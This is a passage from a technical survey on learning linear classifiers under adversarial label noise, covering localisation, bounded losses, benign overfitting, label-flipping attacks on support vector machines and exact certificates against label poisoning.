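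The band cannot narrow indefinitely, since the adversary may have put all its flips inside it. For Gaussian data with 1% of labels flipped, the possible noise rates are:

| Half-width of the band | Share of the data inside | Highest possible noise rate inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 13% |
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 25% |
| 0.0125 | 1.0% | 100% |

The hinge step works only if the noise rate inside the band stays below some constant, so the learner must stop narrowing the band when its width is a constant multiple of OPT. The angle and the error are then also of order OPT. The constant can be large. In Balcan and Haghtalab's account, a hinge step that must reach an error rate of c₀, where c₀ is at most 1/4, tolerates a noise rate of order c₀⁴. This is at most about 0.4% before further constants, compared with the 2.6% possible in the first row of the table. With soft outlier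 removal in each band, localisation also tolerates malicious noise.

Narrowing the band doesn't concentrate bounded noise, because each label in the band is still flipped with probability at most η. Awasthi and colleagues used this to reach an error of OPT + ε for every ε with the same kind of localised hinge steps, on data uniform over a ball. Localisation thus fixes the inconsistency they found in ordinary hinge minimisation. But their proof covers only flip probabilities below 1.8 in a million, and each round multiplies the guaranteed angle by 1 − 10⁻⁸. At that rate, reducing the excess error from its initial 3.9% to 1% takes about 135 million rounds.

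They also explain why averaging cannot replace the hinge step. In a narrow band around w's decision boundary, every example has only a small component along w, while its components perpendicular to w keep their usual size. Any bias from the noise in those perpendicular directions then dominates the average.

### A bounded loss instead of a band

Diakonikolas and colleagues achieve order OPT with a single non-convex loss. It is a smooth version of the mistake count,

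1/(1 + e^(z/σ)),

for weight vectors of length 1. A mislabelled example costs at most 1, however far it lies from the hyperplane. The slope is noticeable only within a few multiples of σ, so the loss acts like a band with soft edges that moves along with the classifier during training.

Flipped labels on distant points have little effect on this loss because D(s) never exceeds 1. In the Gaussian example with 1% of labels flipped, a width of σ = 0.1 gives a stationary point near w\* with a clean error of about 0.1%, compared with 0.9% for the hinge loss. A smaller σ reduces this error but lets an adversary fill the sensitive region with false labels. Under adversarial noise, σ must therefore be at least a constant multiple of OPT. Since OPT is unknown, the learner tries a range of widths and keeps the classifier with the fewest mistakes on fresh data. The same researchers had already used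 this loss for bounded noise, where every sufficiently small width works.

Although the loss is non-convex, their proof shows that with a suitable σ the gradient is large at every angle to w\* except those within order σ of 0 or 180 degrees. Gradient descent therefore ends near w\* or its opposite, and checking the error rate shows which. The method needs about d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε² for the two-step repair, but it avoids the extra factor of ln(1/OPT).

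The proved constants are again too large to be useful at ordinary noise rates. The proof requires σ to be at least 2¹⁵·OPT, even if both constants that describe the shape of the distribution equal 1. The bound on the angle would then correspond to disagreement on a fraction of about 185,000·OPT of a Gaussian distribution. For OPT = 1%, that fraction exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information.

### Offsets and discrete inputs

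All these guarantees assume that the correct hyperplane passes through the centre of the data. The problem is harder when the hyperplane is so far from the centre that one class is rare. Suppose 2% of messages are spam and 0.1% of labels are false. A filter that classifies every message as legitimate has an error of about 2%, or 20 times OPT. To do better, the learner has to focus on the region that contains the spam, but the false labels may be concentrated there too.

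Zheng's algorithm overcomes this for every log-concave distribution that is not confined to a lower-dimensional subspace, reaching error C·OPT + ε for any offset. It first estimates the mean and covariance of the rare class with a method that tolerates false labels. It then minimises a convex hinge-type function to find a region in which both classes make up a constant share of the data. Finally, it shifts the origin and uses the sigmoid loss of Diakonikolas and colleagues inside this region.

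If the region holds 10% of all messages, including the spam, the noise rate there is at most 1%. An error of C × 1% inside the region contributes C × 0.1% overall, so the two factors of ten cancel. Zheng's main geometric result is that a classifier accurate enough inside the region is also accurate outside it. The algorithm does not require the distribution's mean or covariance in advance.

Localisation fails for a different reason when every feature is +1 or −1. Suppose the correct classifier takes a majority vote of three such features. With the weight vector scaled to length 1, three quarters of the inputs lie about 0.58 from the hyperplane, and none lie closer. When the band around the hyperplane narrows past that distance, it drops from holding three quarters of the data to holding none.

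*A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first polynomial-time method with error bounded by a power of OPT for inputs uniformly distributed on the hypercube. The method first identifies the most influential features from the averages of yxᵢ and then estimates their weights. The other features each have little influence, so their weighted sum is nearly Gaussian. For these features, the method minimises the rescaled hinge loss max(0, 1 − z/ε).

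When no feature has a large weight, the hinge step alone has an error of order (1/ε)·ln(1/ε)·OPT + ε. Choosing ε = √OPT makes this √OPT up to a logarithmic factor, the same balance as in the soft-margin argument. The full algorithm's guarantee is much weaker, with an error of order OPT^(1/25) + ε. For OPT = 1%, OPT^(1/25) is 83%, and it falls below 10% only when OPT is below 10⁻²⁵. A version with outlier removal gives the same kind of guarantee under nasty noise.

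### The cost of reaching OPT + ε

For log-concave data, a 2008 method by Kalai and colleagues reaches error OPT + ε for any ε, but its running time grows very quickly as ε shrinks. As Balcan and Haghtalab describe it, the learner first fits a polynomial p(x) to the labels by minimising the average of |p(x) − y|, which is a linear program, and then classifies by whether p(x) exceeds a threshold. The method works because a polynomial can approximate the sign function well on average when the data have light tails. A smaller ε requires a higher degree k, and a polynomial of degree k in d variables has about d^k coefficients.

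For d uniform ±1 features, the running time is d^O(1/ε²). With 100 features and ε = 10%, this is 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ if the hidden constant is 1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that lowering the exponent 2 in 1/ε² by any fixed amount would give a faster algorithm for learning parities with noise, a problem long thought to be hard.

There is similar evidence for Gaussian inputs. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite two 2020 papers that prove lower bounds of d^poly(1/ε) for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does. The bounds apply to most known learning methods but do not rule out every polynomial-time algorithm.

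An error of (1 + μ)·OPT + ε, for any fixed μ > 0, is easier to reach than OPT + ε. Polynomial-time algorithms achieve it on Gaussian inputs. Daniely found the first in 2015, and a 2021 algorithm achieves the same error while returning a single halfspace.

Another way to avoid the barrier is to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Kou and Meka, 2025) uses the best halfspace when each ±1 feature of its input is randomly flipped with a small probability. A rule whose answers often depend on a single feature does worse under these flips, which makes the benchmark easier to match. The algorithm requires inputs with sufficiently light tails, but they need not be uniform. It runs in polynomial time for fixed accuracy and flip probability.

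When the noise consists of false labels, reaching OPT + ε instead of C·OPT + ε would improve the guarantee on clean error by only a constant factor, because no algorithm can guarantee clean error below OPT on Gaussian data.

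## Fewer examples than dimensions

Talwar's theorem for flipped labels requires the number of training examples to be at least of order d, the number of features. Many data sets are far smaller. A medical study may measure 20,000 genes in 200 patients. A kernel support vector machine replaces each input with a feature vector that can have infinitely many entries. The software uses a formula called the kernel to compute the inner products of these vectors without writing them out, and it stores w as a weighted sum of training examples.

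The statement of the dense pancakes lemma does not contain the dimension d, so the lemma also holds for kernel features. The dimension matters only because the sample must have dense pancakes in every direction.

### Why a small sample has empty pancakes

A sharper proof could lower the required number of examples, but a very small sample does violate the condition. The earlier two-cluster example with 10,000 features (centres at ±0.15 along w\*, standard deviation 0.01) violates it when there are only 100 training examples. Each example deviates from its class centre by a vector of length about 1, and in so many dimensions these 100 deviations are nearly perpendicular to one another. A suitable weighted sum of them gives a direction, perpendicular to w\*, in which all 100 label-signed positions are about 1/√100 = 0.1.

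In this direction, 99.7% of new examples land within 0.03 of zero. With τ = 0.06, their pancakes therefore reach no further than 0.09 from zero and contain no training examples.

The lemma needs dense pancakes only in the learned direction. But that direction is also built from the training examples' deviations, so the proof does not rule out that it is close to one of these bad directions.

### Random projection and sparse classifiers

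Talwar works around this by using a random matrix to project every input to k dimensions, with k of order 1/γ², and training on the projected inputs. The projection typically changes the inner product of two unit vectors by about 1/√k. If k is a large enough multiple of 1/γ², this change is small compared with the margin, so most examples keep most of their margin. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/γ² instead of d.

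The projection also spreads the data out. A cluster with standard deviation 1/√d in each of d directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√k in each direction after projection to k dimensions. With a million features, a standard deviation of 0.001 and centres at ±0.15, the lemma holds with up to about 49% of labels flipped. Projecting to 10,000 dimensions gives nearly the same data as the two-cluster example, so the tolerance drops to about 39%, but the required sample is about a hundred times smaller. If the original margin is only C/√d, 1/γ² is of order d and the projection reduces the required sample by at most a constant factor.

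Ordinary kernel machines do not use the projection. Talwar left open whether they need it, and the later papers on dense pancakes do not settle the question. Adhikari and Zeng's 2026 extension to several classes still requires density in every direction.

Zeng and Shen do get below order d when the correct classifier uses only s of the features. For adversarial label flips, their learner discards inputs with an unusually large entry and then minimises the plain hinge loss, with limits on both the length of w and the sum of its absolute weights. The theorem asks for a number of examples of order s ln⁴ d and tolerates a noise rate of 2⁻³² for up to 64 clusters. (The algorithm as printed draws a larger sample, of order s² ln⁵ d.)

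Even for sparse weight vectors, the usual covering argument needs a sample that grows polynomially with d, because pancakes have a width of order 1/√d and the cover must be that fine in ordinary distance. Zeng and Shen instead count two weight vectors as close if they give nearly the same projections on the data. The absolute differences between the weights of two permitted vectors sum to at most 2√s, and two inputs from the same cluster rarely differ by more than about (ln d)/√d in any one feature. The factor 1/√d in this bound cancels the one in the pancake width, so the required sample size depends on s and powers of ln d.

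At moderate sizes, the logarithmic factor can make s ln⁴ d larger than d. With s = 100 and a hidden constant of 1, s ln⁴ d is 3.6 million for a million features and 18 million for a billion features. The result also doesn't answer the kernel question, because a kernel machine never computes individual weights and so cannot limit them.

### Fitting the wrong labels

With far fewer examples than features, a linear classifier can usually fit every training label, including the false ones. The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for all training examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this w whenever the training examples are linearly separable and the length of w is unconstrained. Statisticians call overfitting benign when such a classifier fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts well on new examples.

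The 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions show how this can happen. Let 10 of the labels be wrong, and treat the deviations as exactly perpendicular. The classifier can then be split into a weight a along w\* and a separate weight along each example's own deviation. The part along w\* gives a correctly labelled example a score of 0.15a, so its own deviation must supply the remaining 1 − 0.15a. For a mislabelled example, the part along w\* counts against the false label, so its deviation must supply 1 + 0.15a. The squared length of w is therefore

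a² + 90(1 − 0.15a)² + 10(1 + 0.15a)²,

which is smallest at a = 3.7. Each correct label then needs 0.45 from its own deviation and each wrong one needs 1.55, and the total length of w is about 7.5. A support vector machine with γ = 0.12 permits a length of 8.3, so it too can bring its hinge loss to zero on these labels.

A new clean example has an average score of 0.15 × 3.7 = 0.55. Its own deviation is nearly perpendicular to all 100 memorised deviations, so they add only random variation to the score. The standard deviation of the score is 0.01 times the length of w, or about 0.075. The example is misclassified only if its score falls more than seven standard deviations below the average, so the clean error is practically zero. The same calculation gives a clean error of about 0.2% with 30 wrong labels out of 100, and about 8% with 40.

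The learned direction is 60 degrees from w\* when 10 labels are wrong. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, compare the classifier to a vote to explain why such a tilt can be harmless. If 100 independent experts are each right three times out of four, the majority is still right more than 95% of the time after someone reverses 25 of the votes.

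### The theorem of Chatterji and Long

Chatterji and Long proved that this works for a broad class of two-cluster data. They scale each feature to a spread of order 1, so inputs have length of order √d. Their assumptions use a constant κ between 0 and 1 and a constant C that must be large enough for the given κ:

- A fair coin decides the clean label ỹ, and the input is x = ỹμ + Uq, where U is a rotation.
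- The entries of q are independent with mean zero and sub-Gaussian norm at most 1, which means that their tails fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The average of ‖q‖² is at least κd.
- The adversary may change labels in any way that depends on x, as long as the share of changed labels in the distribution is at most η ≤ 1/C.
- The failure probability δ is below 1/C, and the sample size satisfies n ≥ C ln(1/δ).
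- The dimension satisfies d ≥ C · max( n‖μ‖², n² ln(n/δ) ).
- The separation satisfies ‖μ‖² ≥ C ln(n/δ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some hyperplane fits all the noisy training labels, and the maximum-margin classifier has

clean error ≤ exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c > 0 depends only on κ. The error on noisy labels is at most η higher. As in Talwar's theorem, the noise rate does not appear in the bound on the clean error.

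The clusters may overlap slightly, so the distribution needs no strict margin, and the features need not be log-concave. But the separation must be larger than in Talwar's setting. For the bound to be small, ‖μ‖ must be well above d^(1/4), which is 10 standard deviations for 10,000 features and 32 for a million. If ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4) but stays within a small multiple of √d, the clean error approaches zero as d grows, even when the number of examples stays fixed.

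The theorem does not cover the example with 100 training points. At δ = 1%, n² ln(n/δ) is about 92,000, so the dimension would have to be at least that large even with C = 1.

The theorem assumes an adversary who fixes a rule for changing labels before the sample is drawn. The proof also covers a stronger adversary who sees the data first, because it relies on the lengths of the training inputs, the sizes of their inner products with one another and with μ, and the number of wrong labels. Flipping a label can reverse the sign of an inner product but cannot change its size.

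### Why no example dominates

Long and Servedio showed with four points that, under a convex loss, a mislabelled example far from the boundary can outweigh many correct ones. Chatterji and Long prove that high dimension prevents this. They analyse gradient descent on the exponential loss e^(−z), which leads to the same maximum-margin direction as the logistic loss. With the exponential loss, each example's weight in the gradient equals its current loss.

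All losses equal 1 at w = 0. If one example's loss later becomes much larger than another's, so does its contribution to the gradient, and the next steps reduce its loss faster. Other examples could slow this only through their inner products with it. These are at most of order ‖μ‖² + √(d ln(n/δ)), while an example's inner product with itself is of order d. The condition on d keeps the sum of all n interfering terms below the example's own term, so the ratio between any two losses stays below a constant throughout training.

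The rest of the proof compares two rates of growth. Let R be the sum of the losses at some step.

- Each correctly labelled example moves w·μ upwards by at least ‖μ‖²/2 times its loss, and each mislabelled one moves it downwards by at most 3‖μ‖²/2 times its loss. Since wrong labels are few and their losses are not much larger than the others, w·μ rises by at least R‖μ‖²/4, times the step size.
- The length of w grows by at most a constant times R√d, times the step size.

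Dividing one by the other shows that w·μ/‖w‖, the distance from the cluster centre to the learned hyperplane, is at least of order ‖μ‖²/√d. With this distance, a standard tail bound for sums of independent variables gives the clean error above.

The simulations in the same paper used 100 training examples with features equal to ±1, only some of which were related to the label. With 50 relevant features and 10% of labels flipped at random, the maximum-margin classifier always fit the training data perfectly. In the settings with more informative features, its test error first fell as the number of irrelevant features increased, then slowly rose again. The classifier can use irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, but each one also adds random variation to the score. When the number of relevant features grew like d^0.55 or d^0.65, the test error approached the noise rate. When it grew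 like √d, the error did not improve. Jin had earlier shown that learning is impossible at that growth rate in a related problem without noise.

### Other losses, offsets and networks

Squared loss can lead to the same classifier. In the calculation with 100 examples, every example ended up with a score of exactly 1, so the maximum-margin vector was also the shortest vector that fits the labels by least squares. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, use this equivalence to treat random flips on data with much heavier tails. When the variances are all of order 1, the clean error depends on

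( ηn/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴) ) / (1 − 2η)²,

up to constants, and it vanishes only if this quantity does. When d is much larger than n², the classifier therefore succeeds if ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), and Hashimoto and colleagues prove for Gaussian data that it fails below that threshold.

The term ηn/d does not shrink as the clusters move apart, because a mislabelled example then lies deeper inside the wrong class and the classifier needs a larger memorised component to override the class direction. With 10% wrong labels and n/d = 1%, the centre of the clean data is at most about 13 standard deviations from the learned hyperplane, however large the separation, whereas without noise this distance has no upper limit.

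*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) allows a limited number of directions with large variance, which would widen the pancakes in Talwar's analysis. The shortest least-squares solution still has clean error close to zero when a small constant fraction of labels is flipped. The total variance in the remaining directions must be well above n times the largest variance among them, so that the examples stay nearly perpendicular in those directions. A kernel whose features vary mainly in a few directions may not satisfy this condition.

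Including a bias term adds further conditions for benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) finds that these conditions are strictest when labels are noisy, but do not change the threshold for isotropic data.

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) proved a similar result under adversarial label corruption for networks with one hidden layer in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*. They train the hidden layer by gradient descent on the logistic loss and keep the output weights fixed. The network can have any width, but its activation function must be smooth and strictly increasing, which excludes the standard ReLU. The clusters must also be strongly log-concave. The same argument about loss ratios gives an error on noisy labels of at most η + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cd)). This bound is much stronger than the 2020 bound for linear classifiers because of the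 extra factor of n in the exponent, and it is optimal up to constants when the flips are random.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a guarantee that allows fitting wrong labels to do more damage. The adversary sees the inputs before corrupting the labels, and the learner picks a deep ReLU network at random from all those that fit the corrupted data. The proof does not need nearly perpendicular inputs, but the bound on the clean error is of order Wη, where W is the width of the network and η is the noise rate. At a width of 100, Wη reaches 1 when 1% of the labels are wrong, so the bound no longer limits the error, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

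### Between the two regimes

The table states the two theorems for linear classifiers in the same units, with inputs of length about 1. Each cluster centre is at distance m from the origin, where m equals ‖μ‖/√d in Chatterji and Long's notation.

| | Talwar | Chatterji and Long |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | At least of order d ln(1/γ) + ln(1/β) | At most of order √d, up to logarithms, and at most of order 1/m² |
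| Separation | Margin of at least C ln(1/β)/√d | m well above d^(−1/4) |
| Noise | A constant fraction of labels, chosen by an adversary | A small constant fraction of labels, chosen by an adversary |
| Wrong training labels | The guarantee does not require fitting them | The classifier fits all of them |
| Clean error | At most β | At most exp(−c·d·m⁴) |

Neither theorem covers sample sizes between about √d and d, which for a million features means between a thousand and a million examples. Chatterji and Long suspect that the requirement of d ≥ Cn² ln(n/δ) is stricter than necessary, and trace it to their bound on the loss ratio. The two regimes might meet as n approaches d, because the threshold of (d/n)^(1/4) standard deviations then falls to a constant. Talwar's theorem also requires a margin of a constant number of standard deviations for a fixed target error.

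## Label-flipping experiments and certificates for support vector machines

Security researchers began deliberately flipping training labels almost a decade before Talwar's theorem. Their experiments often use small samples, kernels and data without a margin, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Choosing which labels to flip

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an adversary who controls part of the training data can subvert a support vector machine. They also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, which holds the inner products of all pairs of training examples. If each label flips at random with probability μ, the expected product of two examples' labels is multiplied by (1 − 2μ)². The defence multiplies the off-diagonal entries by the same factor, which spreads the classifier's weight more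 evenly over the examples.

Their attack picked the flips by a heuristic. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, formulated the choice as an optimisation problem. Finding the best flips by exhaustive search would require retraining the classifier for every possible set, and there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. They tried such a search but stopped it after a month because it was making so little progress.

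Their algorithm, ALFA, lists every training example twice, once with each label, and gives the two copies weights that add up to 1. It then alternates between training a support vector machine on the weighted copies and moving weight, within the attacker's budget, to the false labels that the new classifier fits much better than the original one did. After 5 to 10 rounds, ALFA flips the labels whose false copies have the most weight. The original classifier gets these false labels badly wrong, but a different classifier can fit them together. In terms of the dense pancakes lemma, their pulls reinforce one another.

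Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on ten public data sets, with 200 training and 800 test examples, half from each class. They used a linear kernel and a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, whose value falls with the distance between two inputs. For comparison, they also flipped labels at random, starting with the examples nearest to the boundary, and starting with those farthest from it. The table shows the share of training labels that each strategy had to flip to raise the test error to 50%, the level of guessing, averaged over the ten data sets.

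| Labels flipped | Linear kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 71% | 63% |
| At random | 42% | 27% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27% | 11% |

The order of the first three rows fits the analysis of pulls, since a mislabelled example pulls harder against the correct hyperplane the farther it is from it. With a linear kernel, ALFA hardly improves on flipping the farthest examples. It helps more with the RBF kernel. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the inputs are sparsely distributed in that kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space, so a single flip can move the boundary a lot. More training data made the RBF-kernel SVM more robust, as ALFA needed to flip on average 8%, 11% and 13% of the labels with 100, 200 and 300 examples. With the linear kernel, the share stayed between 26% and 30%.

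The averages combine very different results. Against the linear kernel, ALFA had to flip 17% of the labels on one data set and 44% on another, and against the RBF kernel between 2% and 22%. The lowest figures are partly due to poor classifiers. On the data set where 2% was enough, the RBF SVM's error was already above 35% with very few flips, so it had little accuracy to lose.

In a two-dimensional test, where the classifiers were more accurate to begin with, flipping 20 of 100 labels with ALFA raised the RBF machine's error from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another, while random flips hardly changed it. Biggio and colleagues' corrected kernel resisted random flips, but ALFA still greatly reduced its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues kept the weight of the hinge loss relative to the penalty on ‖w‖² at 1 throughout, so their results do not show how much it would have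 helped to regularise more strongly.

### Recent comparisons

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the effect of random label flips using images of digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They trained on 8,000 images of 784 pixels each, in ten classes, after changing a share of the labels to randomly chosen wrong classes.

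| Test accuracy | Digits, no flips | Digits, 20% flipped | Clothing, no flips | Clothing, 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 70.7% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

The linear methods lost 5 to 7 points, while the random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one. This agrees with Mansour and colleagues' argument that richer models can withstand random flips that mislead a linear one. The experiment used a single random seed, and the support vector machine did slightly worse on clothing with 10% of labels flipped than with 20%, so differences of about a point mean little.

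The minimax boosting method of Mazuelas and Álvarez minimises the worst-case error over all distributions on which the average of y·h(x), for every simple rule h, lies within λ of its average on the training data. Here λ is the regularisation parameter. Flipping a fraction η of the labels changes each average by at most 2η. If λ is at least 2η plus the sampling error, the clean distribution is one of those considered, so the computed worst-case error also bounds the clean error. Mazuelas and Álvarez report that the method can outperform existing ones on noisy labels and is also accurate on clean ones. Their experiments use λ = 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 examples, but covering an attack on 10% of the labels would require λ to be more than 0.2.

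Overall accuracy can hide an attack on one class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), relabelling 48 trucks as cars (0.5% of the training labels) made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the training data, and misclassifying every example of a class that rare lowers overall accuracy by at most about 3 points, whatever the classifier.

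An attacker may care about only one prediction, such as the decision on their own loan application. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) ask how many training labels must change before some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives a chosen test point the attacker's label. In one set of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, changing two labels was enough for such a classifier to misclassify a particular 0 as a 4. Across 15 data sets, the average share of labels that had to change could be as low as 3%.

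Computing this number exactly is NP-complete, so Gupta and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds. For the lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true number, because any single classifier that achieves the attacker's goal must disagree with at least the minimum number of original labels in each part.

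The number describes the data and the class of linear classifiers, so a particular learner can tolerate more or fewer label changes. In Long and Servedio's four-point data set, any classifier that gets a penaliser wrong disagrees with half of the labels, so by this measure an attacker needs to change 50% of them. But the hinge minimiser without an offset gets the penalisers wrong after just over 0.6% of the labels have changed.

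### Counting flips by sorting

For a support vector machine with strong regularisation, it is possible to compute exactly how many flips would change one prediction. Consider the version without an offset that minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss. Its solution has the form

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and C,

and it classifies a new input t by the sign of Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, t), where K is the kernel. Each αᵢ is C times the strength with which example i pulls on the classifier. Flipping one label normally changes many of these weights, which makes the effect of an attack hard to predict.

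Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, handle this by writing the optimality conditions for the weights into a mixed-integer program. The program takes exponential time in the worst case and is practical only for a few hundred labelled examples. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, found that the difficulty disappears when C is small enough. If

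Σⱼ |K(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1/C for every training example i,

then every αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels are. The condition keeps yᵢ(w·xᵢ) at or below 1 for every example, so the classifier is the average of yx, as under the unhinged loss.

The prediction is now the sign of Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, t). Suppose there are five training examples of length 1, so C = 0.2 is small enough, and the kernel values for a test input are as follows.

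| Example | Label | K(xᵢ, t) | Contribution yᵢK(xᵢ, t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 2.2, so the prediction is positive. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, which changes the sum by twice that contribution. An attacker must therefore flip labels whose contributions add up to more than 1.1 to make the prediction negative. No single flip is enough, because the largest contribution is 0.8. Flipping the labels with the two largest contributions, which add up to 1.5, lowers the sum to −0.8 and makes the prediction negative.

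This count is exact because no other set of the same size has a larger total. Sorting the contributions takes O(n log n) time, so the method scales to tens of thousands of examples. With several classes, each class has its own score, and changing a label from the predicted class to a rival narrows the gap between their scores by twice the kernel value. The learner repeats the sort for every rival and takes the smallest count.

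The same approach works for kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty of weight λ. For any fixed λ, its prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. The approach needs no smallness condition here, but computing the weights requires the kernel matrix of the whole training set.

### Certified rates on frozen features

Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied the method to image features from networks trained without labels, so an attacker who changes only labels cannot affect the features. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, the features came from SimCLR, which learns to match altered versions of the same image. For MNIST, they came from RotNet, which learns to recognise how an image has been rotated.

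The classifiers on top of the frozen features are presented as infinitely wide neural networks, because training such a network is equivalent to training a kernel method with a particular kernel. The network for CIFAR-10 has no non-linear activation, so its kernel is an ordinary inner product, apart from scaling and possibly a constant, and the experiment in effect tests a linear classifier. For networks of finite width w, the equivalence holds only up to a difference of order (ln w)/√w, so the certificate is exact for the kernel machine but not for a real network.

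A single support vector machine on the CIFAR-10 features still had some certified predictions at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier certificate, based on majority votes, covered no test image beyond 500 flips. That method splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains one classifier on each and takes the majority vote. One flipped label can change at most one vote. If ten classifiers vote 9 to 1 and a tie leaves the answer unchanged, the attacker must change five votes, so flipping up to four labels cannot change the prediction.

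This count assumes that a single flip can always change a vote. If each of the nine classifiers changes its vote only at the fiftieth flip, the attacker needs 250 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute the flips needed for each classifier and combine them into a certificate for the whole vote. With strongly regularised kernel regression on CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified test images could withstand 219 flips when the data was split into 10 parts, compared with 173 when it was split into 1,000. On MNIST the figures were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The higher figures equal 0.4% of the training labels for CIFAR-10 and 0.6% for MNIST.

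Splitting the data helps only when the individual classifiers are fragile. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips could change each regression's prediction, and the certified number of flips grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. At λ = 100, it shrank as the number of parts increased. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, a single regression had a certified accuracy near 80% at a number of flips where the best ensemble's was zero.

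Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy, since the classifier reduces to an average. In cross-validation on the CIFAR-10 features, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive when C was small enough for the sorting method. Accuracy may drop more on other data, as Long and Servedio's noise-free counterexample to the unhinged loss shows.

Randomised smoothing, which Rosenfeld and colleagues introduced for label flips in 2020, gives a certificate based on probabilities. The learner imagines flipping every training label independently with probability q and predicts the class that the resulting classifiers would most reliably choose. If p bounds the probability that such a classifier gives the other answer, the prediction withstands r flips whenever

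r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))).

When p is one in a million, this allows 3 flips at q = 10% and 76 at q = 40%. More random noise hides the attacker's flips better but also makes the classifiers less reliable. If p rises to 1% at q = 40%, the certificate covers only 19 flips.

### Certificates beside the theorems

These measured rates are far below the rate in the earlier example with two Gaussian clusters, where conditions are ideal. With 10,000 features and centres at ±0.15, the contributions to the score of a typical test input are Gaussian with a mean of 0.0225 and a standard deviation of about 0.010. Sorting them shows that, if the training set is large, the attacker would have to flip about 34% of all labels to change this one prediction. Part of the difference arises because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so an attacker can make two classes look alike to the learner by relabelling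 half of one as the other, which takes only 5% of the labels. The median certified rate is still about a tenth of that 5%.

The lemma guarantees a clean error of at most 0.4% on the two clusters with up to 39% of labels flipped. This is consistent with an attacker changing one prediction by flipping 34%, because the guarantee covers the average error over new inputs, and an attacker with a single target may be able to make that target one of the 0.4% that are misclassified. The two figures also assume different amounts of regularisation, but they would be consistent even if the amounts were the same.

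A certificate does not assume a margin, isotropy or log-concavity, but it applies only to one training set and one prediction. It is computed from the labels as given, which may already be poisoned. If they contain fewer flips than the certificate covers, training on the clean labels would have given the same prediction, which may still be wrong. Over a labelled test set, certificates bound the damage from any single attack, because accuracy after r flips cannot fall below the share of test examples that are classified correctly and certified for r flips.

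### Checking for dense pancakes on validation data

Talwar suggests checking the pancakes in the learned direction on clean validation data. If the attacker has flipped at most a fraction η of n training labels, the check could work as follows:

1. Scale the learned weight vector to length 1, call it u, and compute y(u·x) for every training example, using the labels as given.
2. For each validation example, count the training examples whose value lies within τ of its own, where τ is at most γ/2. Subtract ηn, because up to that many may have false labels.
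3. Multiply the result by √(γ² − τ²) and compare it with n√(ηΛ), where Λ is the largest average of (v·x)² over the training inputs for any unit vector v.

The last quantity is the variance-based limit on the pull of flipped examples, and it depends only on the inputs. If the pull of the clean examples exceeds this limit, the lemma guarantees that the classifier labels the validation example correctly. The fraction of validation examples that don't meet this condition is an estimate of β, the bound on the clean error.

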